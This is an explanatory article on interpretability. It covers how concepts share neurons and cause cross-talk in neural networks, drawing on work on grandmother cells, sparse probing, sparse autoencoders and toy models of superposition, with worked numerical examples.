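# Cross-talk between concepts in neural networks and the ideal of one neuron per concept

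## Neurons, concepts and the ideal of one neuron per concept

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, want to know what these numbers mean. This would be easiest if every neuron represented one concept, a property of the input that a person can name, such as "contains a cat" or "is about sport". Trained networks are seldom like this. Many of their neurons respond to several concepts, so activity that signals one concept also partly signals others. This effect is called cross-talk, or interference in many papers.

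*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses "concept" more broadly, for any distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. Most research still deals with properties people can readily understand.

### From activity to a reading

A neuron multiplies each number from the layer before it by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, a single number for each input to the network. A layer of 512 neurons produces a list of 512 numbers, and each neuron is one coordinate. Training sets the weights and biases, and nobody decides beforehand what a given neuron will respond to.

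A neuron's activity is evidence for a concept if the neuron tends to be more active on inputs that have the concept than on inputs that lack it. This evidence can be weak, and it can favour several concepts at once. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Activity in that neuron is evidence for both a cat and a car, so other neurons are needed to determine which is in the picture.

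A concept's reading is a weighted sum of neuron activities. A neuron's weight is positive if its activity is evidence for the concept and negative if it is evidence against it. The concept counts as present if its reading exceeds a threshold. Neurons in the next layer do much the same, with the bias setting the threshold.

Not everything can be read in this way. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives a small example with three-letter strings that start with w or l, continue with i or e, and end in g or f. Only "wig" and "leg" are words, and a decision unit has to switch on for those two alone. If each letter has its own input unit, a final g is evidence for a word and a final f is evidence against one, but the other four letters predict nothing by themselves. No set of weights on these units works, because "wig" and "leg" together contain the same letters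 as "weg" and "lig". The two pairs therefore have the same total input, so both words cannot be above the threshold while both non-words are below it. Adding units for the letter pairs "wi" and "le" solves the problem. If each of them and the g unit has a weight of 1 and the threshold is 1.5, only the two words switch the decision unit on.

### Local and distributed representation

Hinton and colleagues call a representation local if it uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities. A local representation of concepts therefore requires each concept to have its own neuron and each neuron to have its own concept. Either condition can fail without the other, because several neurons may represent one concept and one neuron may represent several. *A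 Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) distinguishes searching for a unit that matches a given concept from searching for a concept that describes a given unit.

A neuron that responds to several distinct concepts is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept is monosemantic. For a neuron to count as polysemantic, Barez and colleagues also require that changing its activity alters the network's behaviour on each of the concepts. The concepts can be unrelated. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a research summary from the AI company Anthropic, mentions a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

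In a fully local network, an interpreter could label each neuron. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) imagine an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual property, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog's snout. The active neurons would then show what the network had detected in a picture.

Labelled neurons would also make the weights readable. A positive weight from a "wheel" neuron to a "car" neuron means that a wheel is evidence for a car. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues traced circuits, which are small sets of features and the weights connecting them, and found a car detector built from wheel and window detectors. Polysemantic neurons make weights harder to read this way. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them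 amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

The local scheme would also permit isolated interventions, which are edits without side effects. Switching off a concept's neuron would remove that concept and leave the effects of every other concept unchanged. Hinton and colleagues damaged a small network that had learned to produce the meanings of 20 words from their spellings, using 20 intermediate units that each served many words. The intact network was right 99.9% of the time. Removing any one intermediate unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words, whereas a network with one unit per word would have lost a single word completely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced exactly the meaning of another word.

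Some researchers who describe these advantages do not think they settle the matter. *Localist LLMs with Recruitment Learning* (2025) says that local schemes allow direct inspection and manipulation, while distributed schemes generalise through shared units. Hinton and colleagues warn about networks that people wire by hand with one unit per concept. If a network's behaviour comes from the whole pattern of interacting influences, its designer may wrongly believe they understand it, even when the units are clearly labelled.

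### Six concepts on four neurons

A small example shows how shared neurons produce cross-talk. Suppose a layer of four neurons, each either on (1) or off (0), has to represent six concepts. The local scheme has room for only four, but four neurons form six pairs, so each concept can have its own pair. When a concept is present, both neurons in its pair switch on. The concept's reading is the mean activity of its pair, which is a weighted sum with a weight of 0.5 on each of those two neurons and 0 on the others.

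| Concept | Neurons | Reading with cat alone | Reading with cat and car | Reading with cat and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 2, 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Sport | 1, 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Boat | 1, 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Snow | 2, 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Music | 3, 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

When only cat is present, neurons 1 and 2 are on and the reading for cat is 1. Car, sport, boat and snow each share one neuron with cat, so their readings are 0.5 even though they are absent. Music shares no neuron with cat, so its reading is 0. A threshold of 0.75 separates the true reading from the cross-talk, and the same threshold works for any other concept that occurs alone.

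Cat and car together switch on neurons 1, 2 and 3. Both concepts correctly read 1, but so does sport, which is absent, because it gets half of its reading from cat's neuron 1 and half from car's neuron 3. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because the absent concept has the same reading as the present ones. A more sophisticated readout wouldn't help either, because the layer is in the same state for cat with car, cat with sport, car with sport, and all three together. Cat and music cause even more errors. They share no neurons, but together they switch on all four, so every concept reads 1. The errors caused by overlap (the sharing of neurons between concepts) therefore depend on co-activation (which concepts are active on the same input), even though the overlap itself is fixed by the code.

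These readings assume neurons that are only on or off. If activity added up instead, cat and car would raise neuron 2 to 2. Snow would then read 1 along with sport, while cat and car would read 1.5. A threshold of 1.25 would sort this input correctly and then miss a cat that occurs alone. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, split the reading of a concept i, in the case where activity adds up, into three parts:

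reading of i = (vᵢ · wᵢ) fᵢ + Σ (vᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + vᵢ · ξ, where the sum runs over every concept j other than i

Here fⱼ is the strength of concept j on the input, wⱼ is the pattern of activity that concept j adds to the layer, vᵢ is the set of weights used to read out concept i, and ξ is any activity that the concepts do not account for. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The first term is the signal, the second is the cross-talk, and the third is a residual. When cat and car are present, the readout for sport has a signal of 0, cross-talk of 0.5 + 0.5, and a residual of 0.

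Training can produce such codes. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 neurons to answer "true" whenever both inputs in any of eight pairs were on. For the pair of inputs 3 and 11, the trained network used neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. For the pair 9 and 13, it used neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14, so the two pairs share neurons 0 and 6. Neuron 4 responded to four different pairs. Inputs 3 and 4 are not a pair, but together they activate neurons 0 and 4, which gives some evidence for "true". This evidence is much weaker than that from the six neurons shared by inputs 3 and 11, and it is offset by neuron 3, whose activity counts against "true". Adler and colleagues call neurons that count toward "true" positive witnesses and neurons that count against it negative witnesses.

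Spreading a concept over more neurons makes false readings rarer. Hinton and colleagues calculated the chance of a false reading in a network where shared units link the spelling of a word, such as "cat", to the elements of its meaning. Each shared unit responds to w words, each word activates u of these units, and an element of meaning switches on only if every active unit supports it. If a proportion p of all words has a given element, the chance that the element switches on for a word that lacks it is [1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u. With ten active units, 20 words per unit and p at 1%, the chance is about 2.5 in 100 million. With 80 words per unit, it is about 1 in 400.

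### Directions, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

In the four-neuron layer, no single neuron represents cat, but equal activity in neurons 1 and 2 does. The layer's activity is a point in a four-dimensional space, and cat is the direction (1, 1, 0, 0). A feature is a unit, usually a direction like this one, that a method or theory treats as representing one concept. Elhage and colleagues treat a layer's activity as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on the current input. A monosemantic neuron is the special case of a feature that lies along a single axis. Such neurons are only worth looking for where a function such as the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. In other places, such as the running total to which the layers of a language model add their results, one could rotate the axes without changing what the network computes. Directions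 also let researchers steer a model by adding to, replacing or fixing the activity of a feature while the model runs. It is doubtful that every concept has a direction. Barez and colleagues list counterexamples and regard the idea as an approximation that holds in some settings.

In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Four dimensions have room for only four mutually perpendicular directions, so if a layer stores six features in them, some must overlap, and a readout along one direction picks up part of another. Superposition leads to polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. Shi and colleagues describe two features that lie along the two axes of a plane. If both are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so there is no cross-talk between readouts along them. They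 therefore define superposition by the directions of the features. Each feature must overlap with another, and a single decoder must recover all of them to within a set tolerance. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding the features of a trained network, which come without labels. It is a second network, which researchers train on recorded activity h from one layer. Its encoder computes a list of strengths, z = ReLU(Uh + b), for many more candidate features than the layer has neurons. Its decoder rebuilds the activity as ĥ = Dz + c, a sum of the columns of D (the dictionary), each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. Training adjusts U, b, D and c to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the active features,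 so that only a few are active on any input. Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but it gives training no useful gradient. Researchers also hold the columns at length 1, since the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every strength and lengthening the columns to match. Afterwards they label each feature from the inputs on which it is most active. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a one-layer language model. They decomposed 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, according to Anthropic's summary of the same name.

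An encoder can do better than the mean readout because it can also subtract. In the version of the four-neuron layer where activity adds up, suppose the encoder computes sport as half the summed activity of neurons 1 and 3 minus half that of neurons 2 and 4, with negative results set to 0. Sport alone still gives a readout of 1. Cat and car together produce the activity (1, 2, 1, 0), for which the sport readout is now correctly 0. The same method works for all six concepts when one occurs alone or two that share a neuron occur together. It fails for cat and music because their joint activity, (1, 1, 1, 1), is the same as that of sport and snow, so no dictionary could distinguish the two cases.

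Some researchers hold that certain neurons stand for a single concept, like the "grandmother cell", a supposed brain cell for one's grandmother. The idea began as a joke, according to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026). Others think overlap between concepts results from storing more concepts than there are neurons. There are then too few perpendicular directions for every concept to have its own, as *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) notes, and the network has to filter the resulting noise. Hinton and colleagues thought that overlap records how concepts relate, so a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions can generalize this to gorillas. Perpendicular patterns would remove the interference, but they would also remove the information about how concepts relate.

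## The view that some neurons stand for a single concept

Saying that a neuron stands for a concept can mean three things. The neuron may respond to the concept, meaning it is active whenever the concept is present. It may be selective, meaning it responds only to that concept. Or it may be unique, meaning no other neuron carries the concept. A fully local representation needs all three. Researchers can test for a response with inputs that contain the concept, but they need a wide range of inputs that lack it to test selectivity, and they can establish uniqueness only by examining the other neurons.

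### Grandmother cells in the brain

The cognitive scientist Jerry Lettvin introduced the term "grandmother cell" around 1969 in a comic story for students. In the story, a neurosurgeon cures a man's obsession with his mother by removing every brain cell that responds to her, then moves on to grandmother cells. Jerzy Konorski had already seriously proposed a very similar idea, which he called "gnostic neurons".

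Horace Barlow made the best theoretical case for the single cell in his 1972 "neuron doctrine", which Feldman (1986) quotes in full in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*. Barlow argued that a description of what each cell passes on to other cells is enough to explain how the brain works, because nothing else in the brain monitors this activity. He also proposed that successively higher sensory areas use fewer active cells, and that faster firing indicates greater certainty that a cell's trigger is present. This makes the cell a natural unit of study. It does not imply that each cell has one meaning, although people often read the doctrine that way.

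Feldman tested the idea of one cell per concept against what was known about the brain. About 100,000 neurons die each day, so a person with one cell per concept should lose a few concepts daily. Feldman thought this objection was weak, because three or five copies of each cell would make such losses very rare. The number of combinations is a harder problem. Vision is sensitive to at least six local properties: orientation, intensity, hue, depth, direction of motion and size. If each has ten distinguishable values, having one cell per combination would take a million cells for each point in the visual field. There are about a million points, so the total would be 10¹² cells, ten times the number of neurons in the brain.

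Cells with overlapping responses are much cheaper. Suppose that each cell is finely tuned to one property and coarsely tuned to the rest. For K properties with N values each, and coarse tuning that spans D values, the number of cells needed per point is

T = K · N · (N/D)^(K−1)

With K = 6, N = 10 and D = 5, this gives 1,920 cells instead of a million. The drawback is cross-talk, here in the form of "ghosts", such as the size of one stimulus combined with the orientation of another.

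Feldman was just as critical of the opposite extreme, in which every concept is a pattern over all the cells, because cross-talk would then be at its worst. Building on work by David Willshaw, Feldman estimated that a memory of a million units is reliable with about 20 active units per concept. Compact codes also need fewer connections. Linking a concept spread over N units to M other concepts takes N × M connections, but adding a single intermediate unit reduces this to N + M. Feldman concluded that each concept uses between 3 and 100 units, and that concepts overlap. This is close to the grandmother cell, but without its selectivity or uniqueness.

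### The Jennifer Aniston cell

In 2005, researchers who recorded from the brains of people with epilepsy reported cells that responded to one celebrity, such as Jennifer Aniston. Magyar and Collins (2014) describe the procedure in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*. In a screening session, the researchers presented about 97 people and objects to find out what each cell responded to. In later sessions, they presented variants of the stimuli that had produced a response. Some cells responded to pictures of a person and also to the person's written and spoken name, which is good evidence that these cells responded to the person rather than to some detail of a photograph.

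The Aniston cell is much weaker evidence of selectivity. It later responded to Lisa Kudrow, who starred with Aniston in the sitcom *Friends*. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* counts this as a sign that neurons represent several concepts at once. A single broader concept, such as the series, would also fit both responses. Magyar and Collins suggest that the cell might encode something that seeing Aniston brings to mind, such as the memory of an episode.

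A direct test of selectivity would have to cover most of the concepts a person knows, which is not feasible. Magyar and Collins instead counted how many of a large number of recorded cells responded to none of the stimuli, to one, to two and so on, and worked out what underlying response rates would produce those counts. A model with a single rate for all cells fitted very badly, but one with two groups of cells fitted the hippocampus well. After correcting for recordings that mix two cells, they estimated that about 4% of cells responded to 2.4% of stimuli and the rest to only 0.06%.

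They relate this rate to the number of concepts that each cell serves:

response rate = (concepts active at once × concepts per cell) / concepts stored

If a person stores a million concepts, a rate of 0.06% makes the product in the numerator about 600. With one concept active at a time, each cell would stand for about 600 concepts. For each cell to stand for only one, a single stimulus would have to activate about 600 concepts. A cell that stood for 600 concepts would still easily be mistaken for a concept cell in the laboratory, because at this rate about 97% of the cells that responded to any of 97 stimuli would respond to exactly one.

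The figure of 600 is rough, because the million is an assumption and electrodes may miss many cells that stay silent throughout. If they miss nine cells in ten, the figure falls to about 60, which is still far from one concept per cell.

### Sparse probing in language models

Artificial networks allow far broader tests, because researchers can record every neuron on millions of inputs. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), an early large study, covers models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which are small by present standards. It uses sparse probing, which measures how well a few neurons predict a concept. The researchers label texts for a concept such as "is in French", record the neurons of one layer, and train a linear classifier that may give a non-zero weight to at most k neurons. Setting k = 1 picks out the single neuron that best predicts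 the concept.

Trying every set of k neurons would take too long, so Gurnee and colleagues first kept only the neurons whose average activity differed most between texts with and without the concept. They then narrowed these to k neurons, either by repeatedly dropping those with the smallest weights or, for small k, by using an algorithm that provably finds the best set. They scored each probe by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that it detects).

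Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers that seemed dedicated to one kind of text. One was active on French, and another on the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages. They had expected such concepts to get their own neurons, because the language of a passage affects nearly every word in it and interference would harm many predictions. Fixing one of these context neurons at zero made the model's predictions much worse within that neuron's context and left other contexts almost unaffected, but the size of the effect depended on the model. Removing one neuron raised the prediction error on French text by 8% in the smallest model and by only 0.2% in the largest, where other neurons probably also carried the information.

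The early layers looked very different. Gurnee and colleagues probed them for 21 compound terms, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Many single neurons distinguished a compound from its parts almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. A researcher who looked only at a neuron's 20 strongest examples would have missed most of these phrases. The summed activity of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of words in the data, because all three respond to that phrase and have few others in common.

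Even for the French neuron, Gurnee and colleagues think selectivity is extremely hard to prove. Someone would have to decide what counts as French (the neuron also responds to French names in other languages) and then search billions of words for rare exceptions. A good score can also mislead. Another neuron they studied detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles made up less than half of the text that activated it. Most text is not a title, so even a low rate of response to other text adds up to many cases. The other cases turned out to be section headings, so "heading" may have been a better name for the concept.

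### A search in a model for tables

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* looked for single-concept neurons in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. The tables held records from a hospital emergency department, and the model had four tasks, such as predicting whether a patient would need intensive care. The concepts were diagnoses at three levels of detail, from 24 broad categories to 5,684 specific conditions. The search covered all 2,304 neurons in the model's 12 layers.

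The method starts from mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activity reduces uncertainty about whether a patient has a diagnosis. For neuron i and diagnosis j, let p(i, j) be the share of all neurons that carry at least as much information about j as neuron i does. The two scores are then

surprisal(i, j) = −log p(i, j)

selectivity(i, j) = surprisal(i, j) / Σ surprisal(i, c), where the sum runs over all diagnoses c

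The study measures saliency, or how strongly a neuron stands out for a diagnosis, using surprisal, which depends only on the neuron's rank. The top neuron for any diagnosis scores log 2,304, or 7.74, even if it carries little information. Selectivity is the share of a neuron's total surprisal that comes from one diagnosis. It reaches 1 only if the neuron ranks last for every other diagnosis, and it tends to be higher when the list of diagnoses is short.

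For each task, the study picked the neuron-diagnosis pair with the best balance of the two scores. The ranks in the table are based on the surprisal values.

| Task | Diagnosis | Neuron's rank for the diagnosis | Surprisal | Selectivity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care within 12 hours | Congenital malformations | 5 | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Admission to hospital | Transport accidents | 7 | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
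| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 7 | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death or intensive care | Transport accidents | 1 | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Two of the four results are statistically significant. Most neurons in the model were neither salient nor selective, and since no selectivity exceeded 0.73, the study concludes that it found no grandmother cells. The ranks also show that selectivity and uniqueness did not always occur together. The most selective neuron in the table was the fifth most informative about its diagnosis, while the neuron that ranked first for transport accidents was the least selective of the four.

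*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, used a newer version of TabPFN with 24 layers. It replaced the ranks with the mutual information itself, scaled from 0 to 1. It also tested significance by shuffling the patients' diagnoses, which avoids the earlier assumption that scores for related diagnoses are independent. Fewer than 1% of neurons were significantly salient and selective. The best pairs now involved diagnoses such as depression, heart failure and obesity, but not transport accidents or congenital malformations. Because the model, scores and data preparation all changed, it is unclear whether the first study's neurons would have held up.

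### How many neurons have a short explanation

In an older count, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a weaker language model. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activity from its explanation alone, and the researchers scored the explanation by the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%.

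A neuron can score badly because it responds to many concepts, because its one concept has no name, or because GPT-4 described it poorly, so the scores do not give a count of single-concept neurons. OpenAI's summary of the same name mentions all three problems and adds that humans wrote better explanations than GPT-4.

A high score also doesn't show that a neuron responds only to the concept in its explanation. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that had scored at least 0.8. On average, a neuron was active for 64% of the test phrases that fitted its explanation, and only half of the phrases that activated it fitted the explanation. A supposed neuron for days of the week did not activate on one "Thursday" but did activate on part of a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.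 The original scores had missed such errors because each was based on ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activity and five chosen at random. Other neurons also carried information about the same concepts. A probe that used one neuron reached an average F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.73 for a probe on the 16 neurons with the most similar explanations and 0.69 for one on 16 random neurons from the same layer.

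More recent work often assumes that a neuron needs several descriptions. *NeuronScope* (2026) sorts the texts that strongly activate a neuron into groups and explains each group separately. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits a neuron's weights into dozens of components and combines them into two descriptions, one for positive and one for negative activity. On 150 random neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these descriptions did better than two alternatives in nearly every comparison. Such improvements do not update the 1.7% figure, because these methods no longer limit each neuron to one short explanation. The figure of under 1% for TabPFN is newer, but it comes from a different kind of model and a stricter test.

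The strongest current case for analyzing networks in terms of neurons does not require each neuron to have one meaning. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. In a task that required going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of neurons encoded the intermediate steps, and changing their activity changed the answer. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) likewise studies small groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that are necessary and sufficient for particular predictions. In both papers the neuron remains a useful unit of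 analysis, but it takes a group of neurons to represent a concept or a step.

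## The view that overlap is the price of storing more concepts than neurons

Many researchers think concepts share neurons because a network has a use for far more concepts than it has neurons. On this view, training would give each concept its own neuron if there were enough of them. Elhage and colleagues describe real networks as noisy simulations of much larger ones, in which every feature has a neuron and nothing interferes. They define a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admit that this definition is slightly circular.

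On this view cross-talk is noise, and it does little harm because most concepts are rare. Hardly any words in a text refer to Martin Luther King, and language models also represent people who presumably come up less than once in a million words. A neuron reserved for such a person would almost always be idle. Two rare concepts seldom occur together, so they can share neurons with only occasional mistakes, which lets the network store more concepts. Many concepts can share neurons this way, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer grows exponentially with its number of neurons.

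### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues tested this idea on networks small enough to inspect completely. The input x is a list of n numbers, each of which is the strength of one feature. A feature is 0 with a fixed probability, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. In the basic version the features are independent of each other. The network has to compress x into d numbers, where d is smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

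h = Wx

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column wᵢ of W is the direction of one feature. The readout uses the same directions, adds a bias to each reading and applies the ReLU. Training adjusts W and the biases b to minimise the squared difference between output and input. The researchers weight each feature's error by an importance they choose, because some features matter more than others to a real task.

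WᵀW is a table with a row and a column for every feature, and the entry in row i and column j is wᵢ · wⱼ. Written out for a single feature, the output is

ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ), where the sum runs over every feature j other than i

The diagonal entry ‖wᵢ‖², the squared length of the feature's direction, multiplies the feature's own strength. The off-diagonal entries multiply the strengths of the other features, so they are the cross-talk. They are the simplest case of what later researchers call interference weights, which link features only because the features share dimensions. If all n directions were perpendicular and had length 1, the table would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the output would equal the input. With more features than dimensions, some must drop out (wᵢ = 0) or overlap.

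Without the ReLU, overlap never pays. Elhage and colleagues show that the loss then behaves like

Σ Iᵢ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)², where I is importance and the second sum runs over all pairs of different features

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. The best compromise is to keep the d most important features in perpendicular directions and drop the rest. The ReLU changes this because it lets some overlap cause no error. If only feature j is active and wᵢ · wⱼ is negative, the reading for feature i falls below 0, and the ReLU sets it to 0, which is the correct value.

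### What the negative bias does

Three directions in a plane can be set 120 degrees apart, so that the overlap between any two is −0.5. One active feature of strength 1 then gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0. Three features therefore fit into two dimensions without error, provided only one is active at a time. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel out and h is 0, as it is when nothing is active. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* illustrates this limit by using the three directions for red, green and blue. A dark red has the same two coordinates as a salmon pink that contains all three colours, but different mixtures of at most two colours never share coordinates.

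Five features in a plane form a pentagon, and some of the overlaps are now positive. Each direction overlaps by 0.31 with its two neighbours and by −0.81 with the other two. When a single feature is active with strength 1, the readings are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative readings to 0 but leaves the two of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 brings these to 0 as well, but it also lowers the correct reading to 0.69.

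Elhage and colleagues found that their networks compensated for the bias with longer directions. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, a feature of strength 1 is again read as 1, but a feature of strength 0.5 is read as only 0.28. Like the threshold of 0.75 in the four-neuron layer described earlier, the bias discards weak readings, most of which are cross-talk, but it also reduces or removes weak but real signals.

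### How the solution changes as features become rarer

How much overlap training produces depends on how often the features are active. Elhage and colleagues found the following solutions for five features of unequal importance in two dimensions.

| How often each feature is 0 | Solution after training |
|---|---|
| Never | The two most important features have perpendicular directions, and the other three drop out |
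| 80% of inputs | The four most important features form two pairs that point in opposite directions, and the fifth drops out |
| 90% of inputs | All five features form a pentagon |

The changes from one arrangement to the next are sudden. The arrangement also depends on which features occur together. When the researchers made certain features always occur together, the network gave them perpendicular directions if there was room, and it placed features that never occurred together opposite each other. This fits the view that overlap is a harmful side effect of storing more concepts than neurons, since the network puts the overlap where it does the least harm.

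Strictly speaking, these networks have no neurons in the middle layer, because no function acts on the coordinates of h one by one. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with such a function, h = ReLU(Wx), using ten features and five neurons. For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss. When features were active on at least half of the inputs, every neuron was monosemantic. With rarer features, some neurons were monosemantic and others polysemantic. When features were active on 4% of inputs or fewer, each feature had its own pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so this is the same code as in the four-neuron layer.

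### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case can be worked out in full. Shi and colleagues store two features in one dimension with W = [1, −1]. Each feature is independently present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0). If the features are cat and car, the stored value h is 1 for a cat alone, −1 for a car alone, and 0 for both or neither. A ReLU readout estimates cat as ReLU(h) and car as ReLU(−h). The best linear readout for cat is p + h/2. The results for p = 10% are as follows.

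| Present | Probability | h | ReLU readings for cat and car | Linear reading for cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.1 |
| Cat only | 9% | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.6 |
| Car only | 9% | −1 | 0 and 1 | −0.4 |
| Both | 1% | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.1 |

The linear readout explains exactly half of the variance in cat, however rare the two features are. Half of the variation in h comes from cats and half from cars, and multiplying h by a constant cannot separate them. The ReLU readout is wrong only when both are present, so its mean squared error is p². The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), and the share that the ReLU readout explains is therefore

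1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

The ReLU readout explains 89% of the variance when p is 10% and 99% when p is 1%, approaching 100% as the features become rarer. When p is above one third, it explains less than half, and it is better to give the whole dimension to cat and always guess the average for car. Tom McGrath solved this case exactly for features of varying strength and a network with no bias. He found one more solution, in which the directions of two common and important features point the same way and the network stores roughly their sum.

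The table shows two kinds of confusion. When only a car is present, the linear readout gives −0.4 for the absent cat. This single-feature confusion can arise whenever that feature occurs without the other, which has probability p(1 − p), or nearly p for rare features. When a cat and a car are both present, they cancel out, and no readout can distinguish the input from an empty one. This two-feature confusion has probability p². If both features become ten times rarer, inputs with only one of them become about ten times rarer, but inputs with both become a hundred times rarer.

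A ReLU removes the error that scales with p and leaves only the error that scales with p². A linear readout keeps both. Its error shrinks as features become rarer, but only as fast as their variance, so the share of variance it explains never improves. The four-neuron layer had the same two kinds of error, and its threshold also removed only the first.

The factor p² depends on two assumptions. The first is that features occur independently, which is often false in language. "Christmas" and "December" occur together far more often than they would by chance, and some researchers think that overlap between such features helps the network. The second is that only two features matter. If a layer stores a million features and each is active on one input in 10,000, an average input activates about 100 of them. Some overlapping features are then active together on nearly every input, so their combined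 cross-talk has to stay small.

The rarity of features also doesn't protect a network against someone who designs inputs to cause errors. An attacker can change many features slightly at once so that their overlaps with another feature all push its reading in the same direction. In the toy model, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed.

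### Why some overlap is unavoidable

The Welch bound gives the least overlap that any arrangement can have. For n directions of length 1 in d dimensions, with n larger than d,

mean squared overlap ≥ (n − d) / (d(n − 1))

The proof starts from the diagonal of WᵀW, which has n ones. The eigenvalues of WᵀW (the factors by which it stretches space along its own axes) therefore add up to n. At most d of them are nonzero, because W maps into d dimensions. If d numbers add up to n, their squares add up to at least n²/d, and the squared eigenvalues have the same sum as the squared entries of WᵀW. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves at least n(n − d)/d as the sum of the n(n − 1) squared overlaps.

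If there is even one more feature than there are dimensions, the right-hand side is above 0, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular, however well the network is trained. The pentagon has a mean squared overlap of 0.375, the minimum for five directions in a plane. The six concepts on four neurons have a mean of 0.2, twice the minimum of 0.1.

Adding more features raises the average overlap only slightly. In 1,000 dimensions, the root mean square overlap is at least 0.022 for 2,000 features and 0.032 for a million. As the number of features grows, this lower bound approaches 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

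The bound applies to the directions in which the layer stores features. A linear readout can use different weights, but it still cannot recover everything. A related bound in Shi and colleagues implies that, for n uncorrelated features with equal variance stored in d dimensions, linear readouts explain at most d/n of the variance on average. This is half for two features in one dimension and 0.1% for a million features in 1,000 dimensions. Features may still be detectable at that level. If a feature is present on 1% of inputs, a readout that is off by 0.1 every time has a squared error as large as the feature's variance, yet a threshold of 0.5 would classify every input correctly.

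### How wide a layer must be to store features

For this reason, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, limit the largest error instead. They ask how many neurons a layer needs to store n features if one fixed linear readout per feature must be accurate to within ε on every input with at most k active features. A width of order k² log n is enough, and a width of order (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary, so the required width is nearly quadratic in k. Because n appears only inside a logarithm, a layer can store exponentially many features if few are active at once.

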